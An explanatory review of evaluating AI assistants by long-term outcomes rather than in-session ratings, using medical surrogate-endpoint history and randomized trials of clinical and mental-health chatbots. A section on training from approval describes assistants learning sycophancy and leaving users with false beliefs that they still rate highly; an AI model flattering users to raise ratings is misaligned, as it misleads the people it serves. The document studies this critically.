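# Long-term outcome measures as hard endpoints for evaluating AI assistants

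## What a hard endpoint is and what could play that part for an AI assistant

In medical research, an endpoint is the outcome that investigators choose in advance to decide whether a treatment works. A hard endpoint is one that matters to the patient in itself and that investigators can record without relying on how pleased the patient was with the treatment. Death is the usual example. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people use for work, study, advice and company, have no agreed hard endpoint. Their makers judge them largely by in-session satisfaction, meaning the ratings, thumbs-up clicks and other signs of approval that users give during a conversation or just after it. A high rating does not show whether the same users are healthier, better off or more capable six months later. A heart trial of the late 1980s is medicine's standard example of how much the answers to two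 such questions can differ.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have extra, badly timed heartbeats run a higher risk of sudden death. By the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so the drugs seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

The investigators first tried patients on encainide, flecainide or moricizine and checked their heart recordings. Of 2,309 patients, 1,727 (75%) showed the suppression the doctors wanted, and only these were randomly assigned to take the drug or a placebo. Everyone in this main comparison had therefore already succeeded by the early measure. After an average of ten months, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs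 had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped that part of the trial.

In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The investigators tested moricizine in a follow-up trial, CAST-II, which *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes. They stopped that trial early too, after excess cardiac deaths in its first two weeks.

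Forty-three patients on the drugs died of arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, compared with 16 on placebo. Another 17 on the drugs died of other heart trouble, compared with 5 on placebo, so a trial that counted only arrhythmic deaths would have missed part of the harm. The non-fatal events that a doctor might have noticed (fainting, heart failure, a second heart attack) were about equally common in both groups, so a physician watching patients one at a time would have seen little sign that the drugs were harmful. At the end of the trial, the investigators still could not explain how the drugs had killed people.

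The extra heartbeats were a surrogate endpoint, an earlier or easier measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a joint glossary of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), reserves the term for measures that trials use in place of directly observing whether patients feel better, function better or live longer. The problem in CAST was this substitution. Extra beats did predict death among heart attack survivors, but a drug that removed them might not prevent deaths, because it could also affect the heart in other ways.

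Other surrogates have failed in the same way. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a drug that cleared up shock sooner in patients with severe sepsis, measured at 72 hours, but raised their death rate. Many surrogates do work, however. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives the example of blood pressure. Lowering it has no immediate benefit for the patient, but repeated trials have shown that it prevents strokes and heart attacks, so makers of new blood pressure drugs need only show that the drugs lower it. A surrogate that works in one disease can also fail in another. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that the time before a tumour grows again predicts survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer, where regulators approved a drug based on this measure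 and later withdrew the approval. Statisticians have tests for whether a surrogate is reliable, and they apply them separately to each use.

People also disagree about which endpoints count as hard. *A randomised controlled trial is not a pilot trial* discusses an argument by Weintraub and colleagues that only health status, survival and cost are true endpoints. On their view, even a stroke is a surrogate, because it matters through its effects on those three. Applied strictly, this definition would make most clinical trials trials of surrogates.

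### What makes death so useful to a trial

Four properties make death a hard endpoint. It matters in itself. Two people reading the same records will rarely disagree about whether it happened. Nobody can reduce deaths merely by pleasing patients. And a count of deaths combines all the treatment's good and bad effects on length of life, including those nobody thought to look for.

The FDA's *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025), draft guidance for makers of cancer drugs, describes survival as objective, easy to measure precisely, and of clear inherent value. It adds that a drug's benefit and its toxicity both affect survival. The agency has seen drugs that acted against the tumour but shortened lives because their toxicity outweighed the benefit, a harm that a scan of the tumour would not have shown.

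The third property gets less attention in oncology, probably because no one expects a patient's gratitude to change recorded survival. It matters a great deal wherever the measure is a person's own report. In a 2011 asthma trial by Wechsler and associates, patients received a real inhaler (albuterol), a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture or no treatment. MDedge reported that lung function improved by 20.1% with the real drug and by a little over 7% in each of the other three conditions. But patients reported 50% improvement with the drug, 45% with the placebo inhaler, 46% with the sham acupuncture and 21% with no treatment, so they could tell treatment from no treatment but not the drug from a placebo.

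Feeling able to breathe has some value, and the investigators granted that placebo effects can be clinically meaningful. But someone who feels better while their airways stay narrow may put off getting help.

### Why approval falls short, and what follows for training

In-session satisfaction does badly on all four properties. A pleasant conversation has some value in itself, but usually not the value the person came for. Users also give the rating before most of the consequences occur, so it can't reflect them. And pleasing the user raises the rating directly, because the rating measures how pleased the user is.

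A user's rating is also hard to interpret. In the experiment behind *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people said whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI, and some got the partner they had not chosen. Ratings were markedly better when people had chosen the AI and received it. But when the researchers had a language model score the AI's replies for empathy, the scores did not differ between people who had got their choice and people who had not. A language model is an imperfect judge of empathy, but the most likely explanation is that people's ratings partly reflected attitudes they already had.

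In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for "disempowerment potential". A conversation had this potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs, or if the user handed the assistant a moral judgement or a personal decision. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average.

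Among users who had apparently gone on to act, approval was well below average when they had sent a message the assistant drafted or adopted its verdict, and many of these transcripts contained expressions of regret. Approval was above average among users who had adopted a false belief, most of whom still held it. So approval dropped only where users had noticed the harm. The design is limited because each thumbs-up applied to a whole conversation, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, and the researchers could not follow anyone beyond the single conversation.

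This matters for alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what people intend and serve their interests, because developers use approval to train assistants as well as to grade them. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score well with that model. This training strengthens whatever raises the score, including accurate help and flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. CAST's drugs happened to improve the surrogate while harming the patient. Training on approval is worse in one respect, because it actively selects for any behavior that raises the surrogate.

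Developers know that user approval is an incomplete measure of an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to predict when users would click a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates of the assistant, its predictions tracked the live rate of these clicks very closely (a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). The paper still recommends pairing the model with separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone. The paper uses the clicks partly because they correlated with long-term retention, meaning that people kept using the product. Retention involves a longer follow-up, but it is still not an outcome that matters to the user, since people keep using many things that do them no good.

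*RLHS* (2025) tests the worry more directly. It trained one version of a small language model on immediate feedback and another on feedback that included some hindsight. People consulted one version about a purchase, decided whether to buy, and gave a rating. Later in the same experiment, they learned how things had turned out and rated again. The version trained on immediate feedback got slightly higher first ratings, but its ratings fell significantly after people learned the outcome. Its first ratings also had no detectable relation to how well the purchase had actually turned out for people, while those of the version trained with hindsight did track the real result.

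It is less clear how much of this applies to current products. Sharma's team wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and selected the ones that one of the preference models used for Claude scored highest. Contrary to expectation, selecting from more answers did not change the share of disempowering answers much. Companies also now train on written principles as well as human ratings. The danger is real, but nobody can tell from the ratings how large it is, which is the reason to measure something else.

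### Treating the assistant as an intervention

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call for that change in *Long-term Measurements*. Researchers have often given language models personality questionnaires, as if the model were the person under study. Mitchell and colleagues want them to treat the model as an intervention on people and to measure its effects with the tools of the behavioural sciences. They ask for measures of how users' behaviour shifts and for datasets that span long periods. They also ask for training methods that account for these shifts, because current methods use only immediate preferences.

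One of their examples shows what evaluating a single session can miss. A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be curious, but a user who does so over ten weekly conversations may be in growing trouble, even though the amount of text is about the same.

This position paper reports no new data. It acknowledges that the trials it cites ran for between three and twelve weeks, that people drop out of such trials, and that participants may behave differently when they know someone is logging their chats. Most of the scales it surveys are self-reports. A newer idea is to have a model infer a user's state from the text of their chats, but the paper acknowledges that a user who never mentions a symptom may still have it.

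Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) draw a similar conclusion from the history of social media in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. Every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole narrows what a person sees. Likewise, finding no bad reply in a sample of an assistant's answers does not show that months of use are safe. To answer the obvious objection about cost, they propose scaling the evidence to the product's role, so that a tool for one isolated task needs less study than a product that people consult every day about their personal lives.

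### The candidates

Neither paper settles which outcome to count, and Li and colleagues doubt that any single score could resolve every question about a user's interests. The table below compares eight candidates on the four properties, with death and in-session satisfaction included for reference.

| Outcome | What a researcher might record | Matters in itself | Unambiguous | Pleasing the user cannot improve it | Nets benefit against harm |
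|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Death from any cause* | Date of death | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for length of life |
| *In-session satisfaction* | Thumbs-up clicks, star ratings | A little | No | No | No |
| Health events | Hospital admissions, relapses | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly: health only |
| Symptom scales | Depression or anxiety questionnaires | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly: one condition at a time |
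| Money | Profit, income, debt | Partly: a means to other things | Yes, with good accounts | Yes, with independent records | Partly: financial effects only |
| Unaided skill | Test scores without the assistant | Partly: depends on needing the skill | Yes | Yes | No: leaves out what people achieve with the assistant |
| Social contact | Time spent with other people | Partly: quality counts too | Partly | Mostly | No |
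| Decision quality | Whether a choice met the person's goals or fitted the facts | Yes | Partly: needs an agreed standard | Mostly | Partly: one decision at a time |
| Later regret | Whether people would choose the same again | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly: only harms the person has noticed |
| Independent expert judgement | Blind ratings by doctors, teachers or lawyers | No: a judgement about outcomes | Partly | Yes, though an answer can please the expert instead | Partly: what the expert can see |

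A reasonable person could change several of these marks by one step, but that would not make any other row match the first. No single outcome can serve as a hard endpoint for AI assistants the way death does for heart drugs.

Hard endpoints are more difficult to use for AI assistants than for heart drugs, partly because a heart drug has one purpose. The same person may use an assistant for a tax form and a break-up on the same day, and the results can't be measured in a common unit. Grave events are also likely to be rarer among assistant users than deaths were in CAST, where 3% of the placebo group died within ten months and fewer than 1,500 patients were enough to show that the drugs were increasing deaths. If a grave event happens to one user in a thousand each year and an assistant raises that rate by a quarter, a year-long trial would need roughly 280,000 people in each group for an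 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Symptom scales are rated well here, despite the asthma trial, because pain and low mood are known only to the person who has them. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group counts patients' reports as proper measures of outcome, alongside reports by clinicians and other observers and tests of performance. An evaluation that excluded self-report would have to leave out depression. Careful wording can make self-reports harder to improve by charm. A charming assistant is less likely to change how someone says they slept last week than how much they say they liked the assistant, though the asthma trial shows that reports of symptoms can still be swayed.

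Unaided skill has a different problem as an endpoint, which is that losing a skill is not always harmful. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but owns a GPS receiver has lost a skill without necessarily losing any control over their life. A worse score without the assistant is a bad result for a trainee surgeon, but it may not matter for someone who used to format spreadsheets by hand.

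Regret could correct in-session satisfaction because the same person judges the conversation again later, but it can miss harm. In the Claude conversations, most of the people who had taken on false beliefs expressed no regret. Expert judgement doesn't depend on users expressing regret, but experts have rated things highly that turned out not to help.

### Medicine's own trouble with endpoints

Medicine is still debating which outcomes to measure. In October 2025 the Duke Clinical Research Institute, a trials centre in North Carolina, convened a meeting on whether research should move beyond death and similar outcomes. The institute's *From Survival to Significance* reports the discussion, much of which would be familiar to anyone planning a trial of an AI assistant.

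Trials of preventive treatments in healthy people can need decades of follow-up before enough participants fall ill, and few sponsors will pay for that. Regulators, insurers and patients also want different things at different times. A company needs the regulator's approval first, so it chooses endpoints with the regulator in mind, while patients care about longer-term results. Surrogate endpoints are also used inconsistently. A treatment's effect on a measure of declining kidney function predicts its effect on kidney failure very well, yet the FDA has accepted that measure only in some studies. A measure of tumour regrowth is widely used despite its weak link to survival.

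Heart trials often combine outcomes into a total called "major adverse cardiovascular events", in which a death, a stroke and a heart attack each count as one. This total leaves out most of what a patient would want to know. Participants at the Duke meeting discussed an alternative, the Desirability of Outcome Ranking. Patients, doctors and others first rank whole outcomes, say from "recovered with no side effects" down to "died". Investigators then place each participant in one of these categories and compare the two groups, which gives a single estimate of net benefit that includes side effects. The method seems well suited to assistants because their effects are so mixed, provided that people can agree on the ranking. Statistics can't settle, for example, whether someone who earns more but sees fewer friends is better or worse off.

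The FDA's practice in cancer trials suggests a more modest step. Survival is often impractical as the main endpoint in these trials because patients live for a long time or switch treatments midway, but the agency still wants every randomized cancer trial to collect survival data as a check for harm. In *Interim OS Guidance Public Comments Submitted*, a reply to the FDA's draft guidance, the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research asks the agency to make clear that survival is one part of a wider weighing of benefits and risks, which is compatible with the FDA's position. A trial of a tutoring assistant could likewise use exam results as its main endpoint and still record whether students stopped seeing their friends.

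### How to read a trial

Suppose researchers want to know whether an assistant helps unemployed people find work. In a randomized trial, they could recruit 200 people and randomly assign each one to get the assistant or not. People who choose to use an assistant may be younger or more determined than those who don't, and either difference could affect who finds a job. Random assignment balances such differences between the groups, except for those that remain by chance, so the researchers can attribute a later difference in employment to the assistant.

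The other 100 people get a printed guide to job hunting. The guide is the comparator, and the result depends on it, since an assistant might do better than a printed guide but worse than a good human adviser. After a follow-up of six months, 50 of the 100 assistant users and 40 of the 100 guide readers have a job. The odds of having a job are 50 to 50, or 1, in the first group and 40 to 60, or 0.67, in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.5, where 1 would mean no difference. The assistant users are 1.25 times as likely to have a job (50% against 40%), which is the risk ratio, but readers often misread the odds ratio as meaning that they are 1.5 times as likely. The two ratios are close only when the event is rare, as in CAST, where the risk ratio was 2.5 and the odds ratio works out at about 2.7.

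With so few people, chance alone could produce a gap like this one. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that the data leave plausible, runs from an odds ratio of about 0.86 to about 2.6. Because the range includes 1, which means no effect, this is a null result. But the data fit anything from a small harm to a large benefit, so they don't show that the assistant is useless.

When an outcome is a score, researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores vary within a group. If scores on a loneliness questionnaire have an SD of 10 points and the assistant users average 2 points lower than the guide readers, the effect is 0.2 SD. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average assistant user is less lonely than about 58% of the guide readers.

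Finally, participants may drop out before the outcome is measured, which is called attrition. In a long trial, this can damage the result more than a small sample can. Suppose 20 of the assistant users stop answering messages before the six months are up, and all 20 are still out of work. The researchers now see 50 jobs among 80 people, or 63%, and the gap between the groups has grown from 10 percentage points to more than 22, even though no one else has found a job.

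## Trials that count health events and symptoms

Health events and symptom scales are the two candidate outcomes closest to what medical trials already measure, and randomized trials of AI assistants have used both. The largest of the trials described here took place in Kenya, where the assistant advised clinicians, but patients never saw it.

### Treatment failure in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. Penda built an assistant called AI Consult into the clinics' record system. As an officer types up a visit, the software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The officer sees a green signal if the model finds no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one. Officers can follow the advice, copy parts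 of it into the record or ignore it.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this tool at 16 clinics. The researchers randomly assigned officers rather than patients, because an officer who used the assistant with one patient might apply what they learned from it to the next. Of the 103 officers, 52 had the assistant and 51 worked without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025 and followed each for 14 days.

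The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety problem, from an inappropriate prescription to death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two family doctors separately reviewed each reported event, and a third settled disagreements. The patients, the callers and the reviewing doctors did not know which officers had the assistant.

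This outcome is firmer than a satisfaction score but only partly a hard endpoint. It counts a death the same as a return visit for a lingering cough. It also includes inappropriate prescriptions, which depend on a judgement about the care and may not have affected how the patient felt.

The analysis included 9,347 patients. Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 whose officer had the assistant (2.2%) and for 94 of the 4,654 whose officer did not (2.0%). The paper's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, meaning that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, meaning that the odds were about 8% higher.

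### How both numbers can be right

The most likely explanation is that the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. Suppose one clinic sees mostly mild cases and another sees serious ones. Treatment fails at the first clinic for 1% of patients without the assistant and 0.8% with it, and at the second for 4% without it and 3.2% with it, so the assistant does better at both. The first clinic treats 3,000 patients without the assistant and 1,000 with it, while the second treats 1,000 without it and 3,000 with it. The combined totals are 70 failures among 4,000 patients without the assistant (1.75%) and 104 among 4,000 with it (2.6%). The assistant seems harmful only because more of its patients came from the clinic with serious cases.

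Those figures are invented, but patients in the real trial were spread just as unevenly. The Pipeline clinic contributed 585 patients without the assistant and 90 with it, while Kawangware contributed 24 without it and 329 with it. The investigators therefore used a statistical model with a separate baseline failure rate for each clinic and each officer, and estimated the assistant's effect relative to those baselines. In a related analysis, the estimates favoured the assistant at 14 of the 16 clinics. The method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

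A result that changes direction after adjustment warrants more caution than one visible in the raw counts. But the clinics differ so much that the raw gap between 2.2% and 2.0% is poor evidence of harm.

The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so this is a null result, compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. Across all patients, Agweyu and colleagues estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. A benefit that large now looks unlikely, but either a reduction of a quarter or no effect is quite possible.

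Attrition was low, but the investigators lost contact with 61 patients in the assistant group and 29 in the other. This difference of 32 is small compared with 9,347 patients, but more concerning given that each group had only about 100 failures.

The trial also recorded deaths and hospital admissions, which are much closer to hard endpoints. Fourteen patients in the assistant group and 17 in the other group died or were admitted to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, which includes both a large benefit and a near doubling of the odds. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and the investigators decided not to extend the trial. They describe the assistant as safe in their abstract, but these results fit better with their warning in the discussion that the absence of a visible difference does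 not establish equal safety.

### Better notes and the same satisfaction

A panel of family doctors rated the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the assistant for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. All three intervals were well above 1. An earlier study at the same clinics also found fewer expert-rated errors with a nearly identical tool.

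The ratings could serve as a surrogate endpoint for patients' recovery, but they improved without a clear improvement in recovery. There are several possible reasons. About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, so even much better care could have prevented few failures. Penda already audited its officers and gave them feedback, which may have left less to improve. Officers also often disregarded some or all of the assistant's advice. In 1,000 visits with a red alert, the experts considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 20% of the visits and partly in another 57%. The experts thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

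The notes may also have improved more than the care. Officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into the record, so a doctor reading a good treatment plan may have been reading GPT-4o's plan. Prescribing changed less. Among patients with a fever, antibiotic treatment was correct for 42% in the assistant group and 46% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The assistant group spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run, but the investigators had not planned that comparison.

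Among the 826 patients who answered the survey, median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both groups. This is not surprising, since patients never used the assistant and did not know whether their officer had it. They rated the consultation, so their ratings can't show how well a user's approval of a chatbot predicts that user's health. A satisfaction survey alone would have missed any difference the doctors saw in the notes.

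The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two of the investigators hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the study.

### A year with a chatbot for new mothers

Rosie is a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and infant health. Its developers built it with help from the communities it was meant for, because mothers from ethnic minorities in the United States face higher health risks around birth. A randomized trial in *JAMA Network Open* followed its users for 12 months, the longest follow-up of any trial in this section. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports the results.

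The investigators enrolled 400 people who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got Rosie, and the other half joined a book club that sent them a children's book every month. Rosie's users earned 50 cents for each question they asked, up to $45. Veeva's *Rosie the Chatbot*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, adds that everyone knew which group they were in and that users were expected to rate the answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

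The main outcomes were scores on two standard questionnaires. The PHQ-9 scores depression from 0 to 27, based on how often a person has had nine symptoms in the past two weeks. The GAD-7 scores anxiety in the same way, from 0 to 21. After a year, Rosie's users scored 0.23 points lower on depression and 0.10 points higher on anxiety than the book club members. Both differences are tiny, and the confidence intervals exclude an average benefit of much more than one point on either scale.

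These intervals are narrow enough to be informative, but only about the average participant, who was not depressed. The median score at the start was 3 for depression and 2 for anxiety, so most participants had almost no symptoms to reduce. The trial was too small to show whether Rosie prevented or contributed to cases of moderate or severe depression, which a minority of participants had at 12 months. Such depression was 1.28 times as common among Rosie's users, with an interval from 0.70 to 2.36.

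The results for health care were also null. Emergency visits were 20% more frequent with Rosie, but the interval runs from 17% fewer to 74% more, so Rosie could have either reduced or increased them. For check-ups after birth, the interval runs from 8% less likely to 1% more likely, which nearly rules out any useful increase.

One result was unfavourable to the chatbot. Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, Rosie's users reported 40% more pregnancy complications (interval 2% to 92%). The difference did not appear when the investigators analysed all the survey rounds together, and with so many secondary outcomes, one such result could easily be chance. The investigators also suggest that Rosie may have made users more aware of their symptoms. A woman who has learned what pre-eclampsia is may report it where another woman would report a headache. If so, the chatbot increased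 the reporting of complications without increasing their number.

### Two therapy chatbots for people in distress

Rosie's developers built it to inform people. Two other trials tested chatbots meant to treat distress, and both gave better results.

Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a chatbot that draws on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) describes their trial of 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. The investigators gave 106 people Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Therabot users got a daily prompt to talk to it for four weeks and could continue without prompts for four more. Then the people on the waiting list got it too.

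Over the first four weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group, a difference of about 3.5 points. By eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points, a difference of about 3.7, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the paper. The benefit for anxiety at four weeks was large, at 0.84 SD, but the interval from 0.38 to 1.30 leaves its true size uncertain. Only seven people left the trial.

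Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives Therabot's best-known result, an average 51% reduction in depressive symptoms. That figure is the change among Therabot users, without subtracting the change in the comparison group. By week eight, people on the waiting list had improved more than half as much as the Therabot users. People tend to volunteer for such trials when they feel especially bad, and many would feel better two months later even without treatment.

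Staff also supervised Therabot during the trial, reviewing its messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, according to *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary from CTBH, a Dartmouth research centre. The results may not hold for a chatbot without this supervision. In a letter to MindSite News, *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, the chair of the Psychotherapy Action Network objected that Therabot's developer had run the trial and that the comparison group was given no treatment. Both objections are fair, but neither shows that the benefit wasn't real.

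*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a much larger trial with a longer follow-up, by economists at the University of Texas at Austin. They recruited 1,964 women in Mexico through Facebook and Instagram, all with at least mild distress and most with modest incomes. Half got free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines a CBT-based chatbot with a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments. The other half got it six months later.

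Over six months, the app improved an index of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being by 0.29 SD. The effect was about 0.30 SD in the first two months and 0.25 SD at six months, a decline that could be due to chance. At the follow-up surveys, 50% of the women with the app had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those without it. Severe depression was also less common with the app, so there was no sign that it helped most women while causing crises in a vulnerable few. Experts surveyed by the team had predicted an effect of only about 0.12 SD at two months.

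Women with the app missed 0.08 fewer days of work per week than the other group, a 16% reduction that adds up to about two days over six months. They were also 3 percentage points more likely to be working at all, though the team had not planned to test this. They slept about ten minutes longer a night. They were about a third more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month, which goes against the worry that such apps replace human care. The extra therapy explained at most about 5% of the gain in mental health.

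Attrition was modest for such a study, with 82% of the women answering the six-month survey and no clear difference between the groups. However, the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the rest of the app, and the diary and exercises may have contributed to the result.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Symptoms at the start | Comparator | Use | Longest comparison | Effect on depression score |
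|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Clinically significant | Waiting list | About 6 hours on average | 8 weeks | 3.7 points lower |
| Mindsurf | At least mild distress | Delayed access | About 4 hours on average | 6 months | About 1.5 points lower |
| Rosie | Mostly none | Book club | 98% asked at least one question | 12 months | 0.2 points lower (null result) |

The scores are nearly comparable, since the Mindsurf trial used a version of the PHQ-9 with one question removed.

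Participants' distress at the start is probably the biggest reason for the difference. Someone who scores 3 on the PHQ-9 can't improve by 3.7 points. The Mindsurf trial directly supports this explanation, because the women who began in the worst mental health gained the most. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, a three-month pilot with 30 mothers, had the same difficulty because their scores also started low.

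A trial's result also depends on what the assistant is compared with. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with no intervention among 147 adults, none of whom were in psychiatric treatment. After three weeks, the therapy chatbot had reduced depression scores by 0.47 SD compared with no intervention, but the difference between it and ChatGPT was 0.03 SD. A company could truthfully advertise the improvement over no intervention, but someone deciding whether to pay for the therapy app would need the comparison with ChatGPT.

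Kuta and colleagues' trial was so small that it could have missed a modest advantage for the therapy chatbot, and more of that chatbot's users dropped out. Both chatbots may have helped, or people in both groups may have reported feeling better because they were doing something about their problems. Some comparison groups partly control for this second possibility. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, describes a two-week trial in which students who used Woebot, an older CBT chatbot, had depression scores about 0.44 SD lower than students who only got information.

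Rosie's comparator seems less important. The investigators think the book club's optional contact with staff may have narrowed the gap between the groups, but a monthly picture book is unlikely to help as much as a treatment for depression.

How people use a tool may matter more than what kind of tool it is. ChatGPT is not a therapy product, but Kuta and colleagues told participants to talk to it about whatever was bothering them, as if it were an AI therapist. Rosie's users earned money for asking questions about maternal and infant health. A mother who asks when to start solid food may get a good answer without becoming less anxious.

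The amount of use explains little of the benefit. Only 10% of the women offered Mindsurf were still using it in the last week of the trial, yet most of the benefit remained. After three months, Angelucci and colleagues gave a random half of the app group another three months of access. Those women used the app for 68 more minutes with no further gain in mental health, probably because they had already learned what it could teach them, such as keeping a regular bedtime. The experiment tested only later use, so a few more hours in the first weeks might still help. In the Rosie trial, heavier users were more anxious, but anxious mothers may have asked more questions.

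The trials also differed in length of follow-up, and a benefit might fade between two months and twelve. But the Rosie investigators found no sign of an earlier benefit in their other survey rounds. The effects of Therabot and Mindsurf after a year are harder to learn, because both teams eventually gave the chatbot to the comparison group. A waiting list makes recruitment easier, but the randomized comparison ends once the people on the list get the treatment.

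### What an event shows that a symptom score cannot

Symptom scores are practical because every participant has one, so a trial can detect a difference with fewer people. The Therabot trial found a difference with 210 participants, whereas deaths and hospital admissions in the Penda trial provided almost no information, even with more than 9,000.

Expectations can change the symptoms people report, as in the asthma trial described earlier. Therabot and Mindsurf users knew they had a new treatment, and people on the waiting lists knew they didn't. That knowledge could account for some of the benefit in both trials.

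Angelucci and colleagues found no larger effects among women prone to giving socially desirable answers, and telling some participants the study's main hypothesis did not increase the effects. These checks make it unlikely that the women reported improvements just to please the researchers. They are less informative about whether women felt better because they expected to. Improvement caused by expectation may still be worth having, but it would not show that the chatbot's advice was good.

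Events are less open to this kind of influence if someone other than the participant records them, but participants reported most of the events in these trials themselves. The Mexican women reported missed days of work, and Rosie's users reported emergency visits and complications. Such reports depend on memory and, as the complications suggest, on what people have learned to call an event. Payroll and hospital records would avoid both problems.

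The Penda trial also began with patients' own accounts, collected by phone, but those patients did not know whether an assistant had been involved in their care, so their expectations could not favour one group. Patients can be blinded in this way when a clinician uses the assistant, but this is much harder to arrange when they use it themselves.

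## Independent expert judgement as an endpoint

Experts can judge an assistant's advice right away, while its outcomes would take months to appear. A doctor who reads a treatment plan can see that it lacks the right antibiotic without waiting for the patient to get worse. The doctor did not chat with the assistant, so the doctor should be less swayed by its charm than the user would be. Experts also rate every case, whereas a trial that counts hospital admissions yields little information from the many patients who stay well.

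But an expert's rating is a surrogate endpoint, because it is an opinion about what will happen to someone. Its quality as a surrogate depends heavily on what the expert can see. In a study in Nigeria, doctors who had examined the patients and doctors who had only read the records rated some of the same treatment plans and reached different conclusions.

### The Kano study

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant with community health extension workers at two private clinics in the city of Kano between January and May 2025. These workers hold a three-year diploma and are often the main providers in understaffed public clinics. After seeing each patient, the worker wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and treatment. A language model then gave short feedback, and the worker could revise the plan. The researchers therefore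 had two plans by the same worker for every patient, one from before the feedback and one from after.

Neither of the worker's two plans affected the patient's care. A physician at the clinic did a new examination, wrote a separate plan and treated the patient. Usually that evening or the next day, the physician rated the worker's plans, labelled A and B, without knowing which was which.

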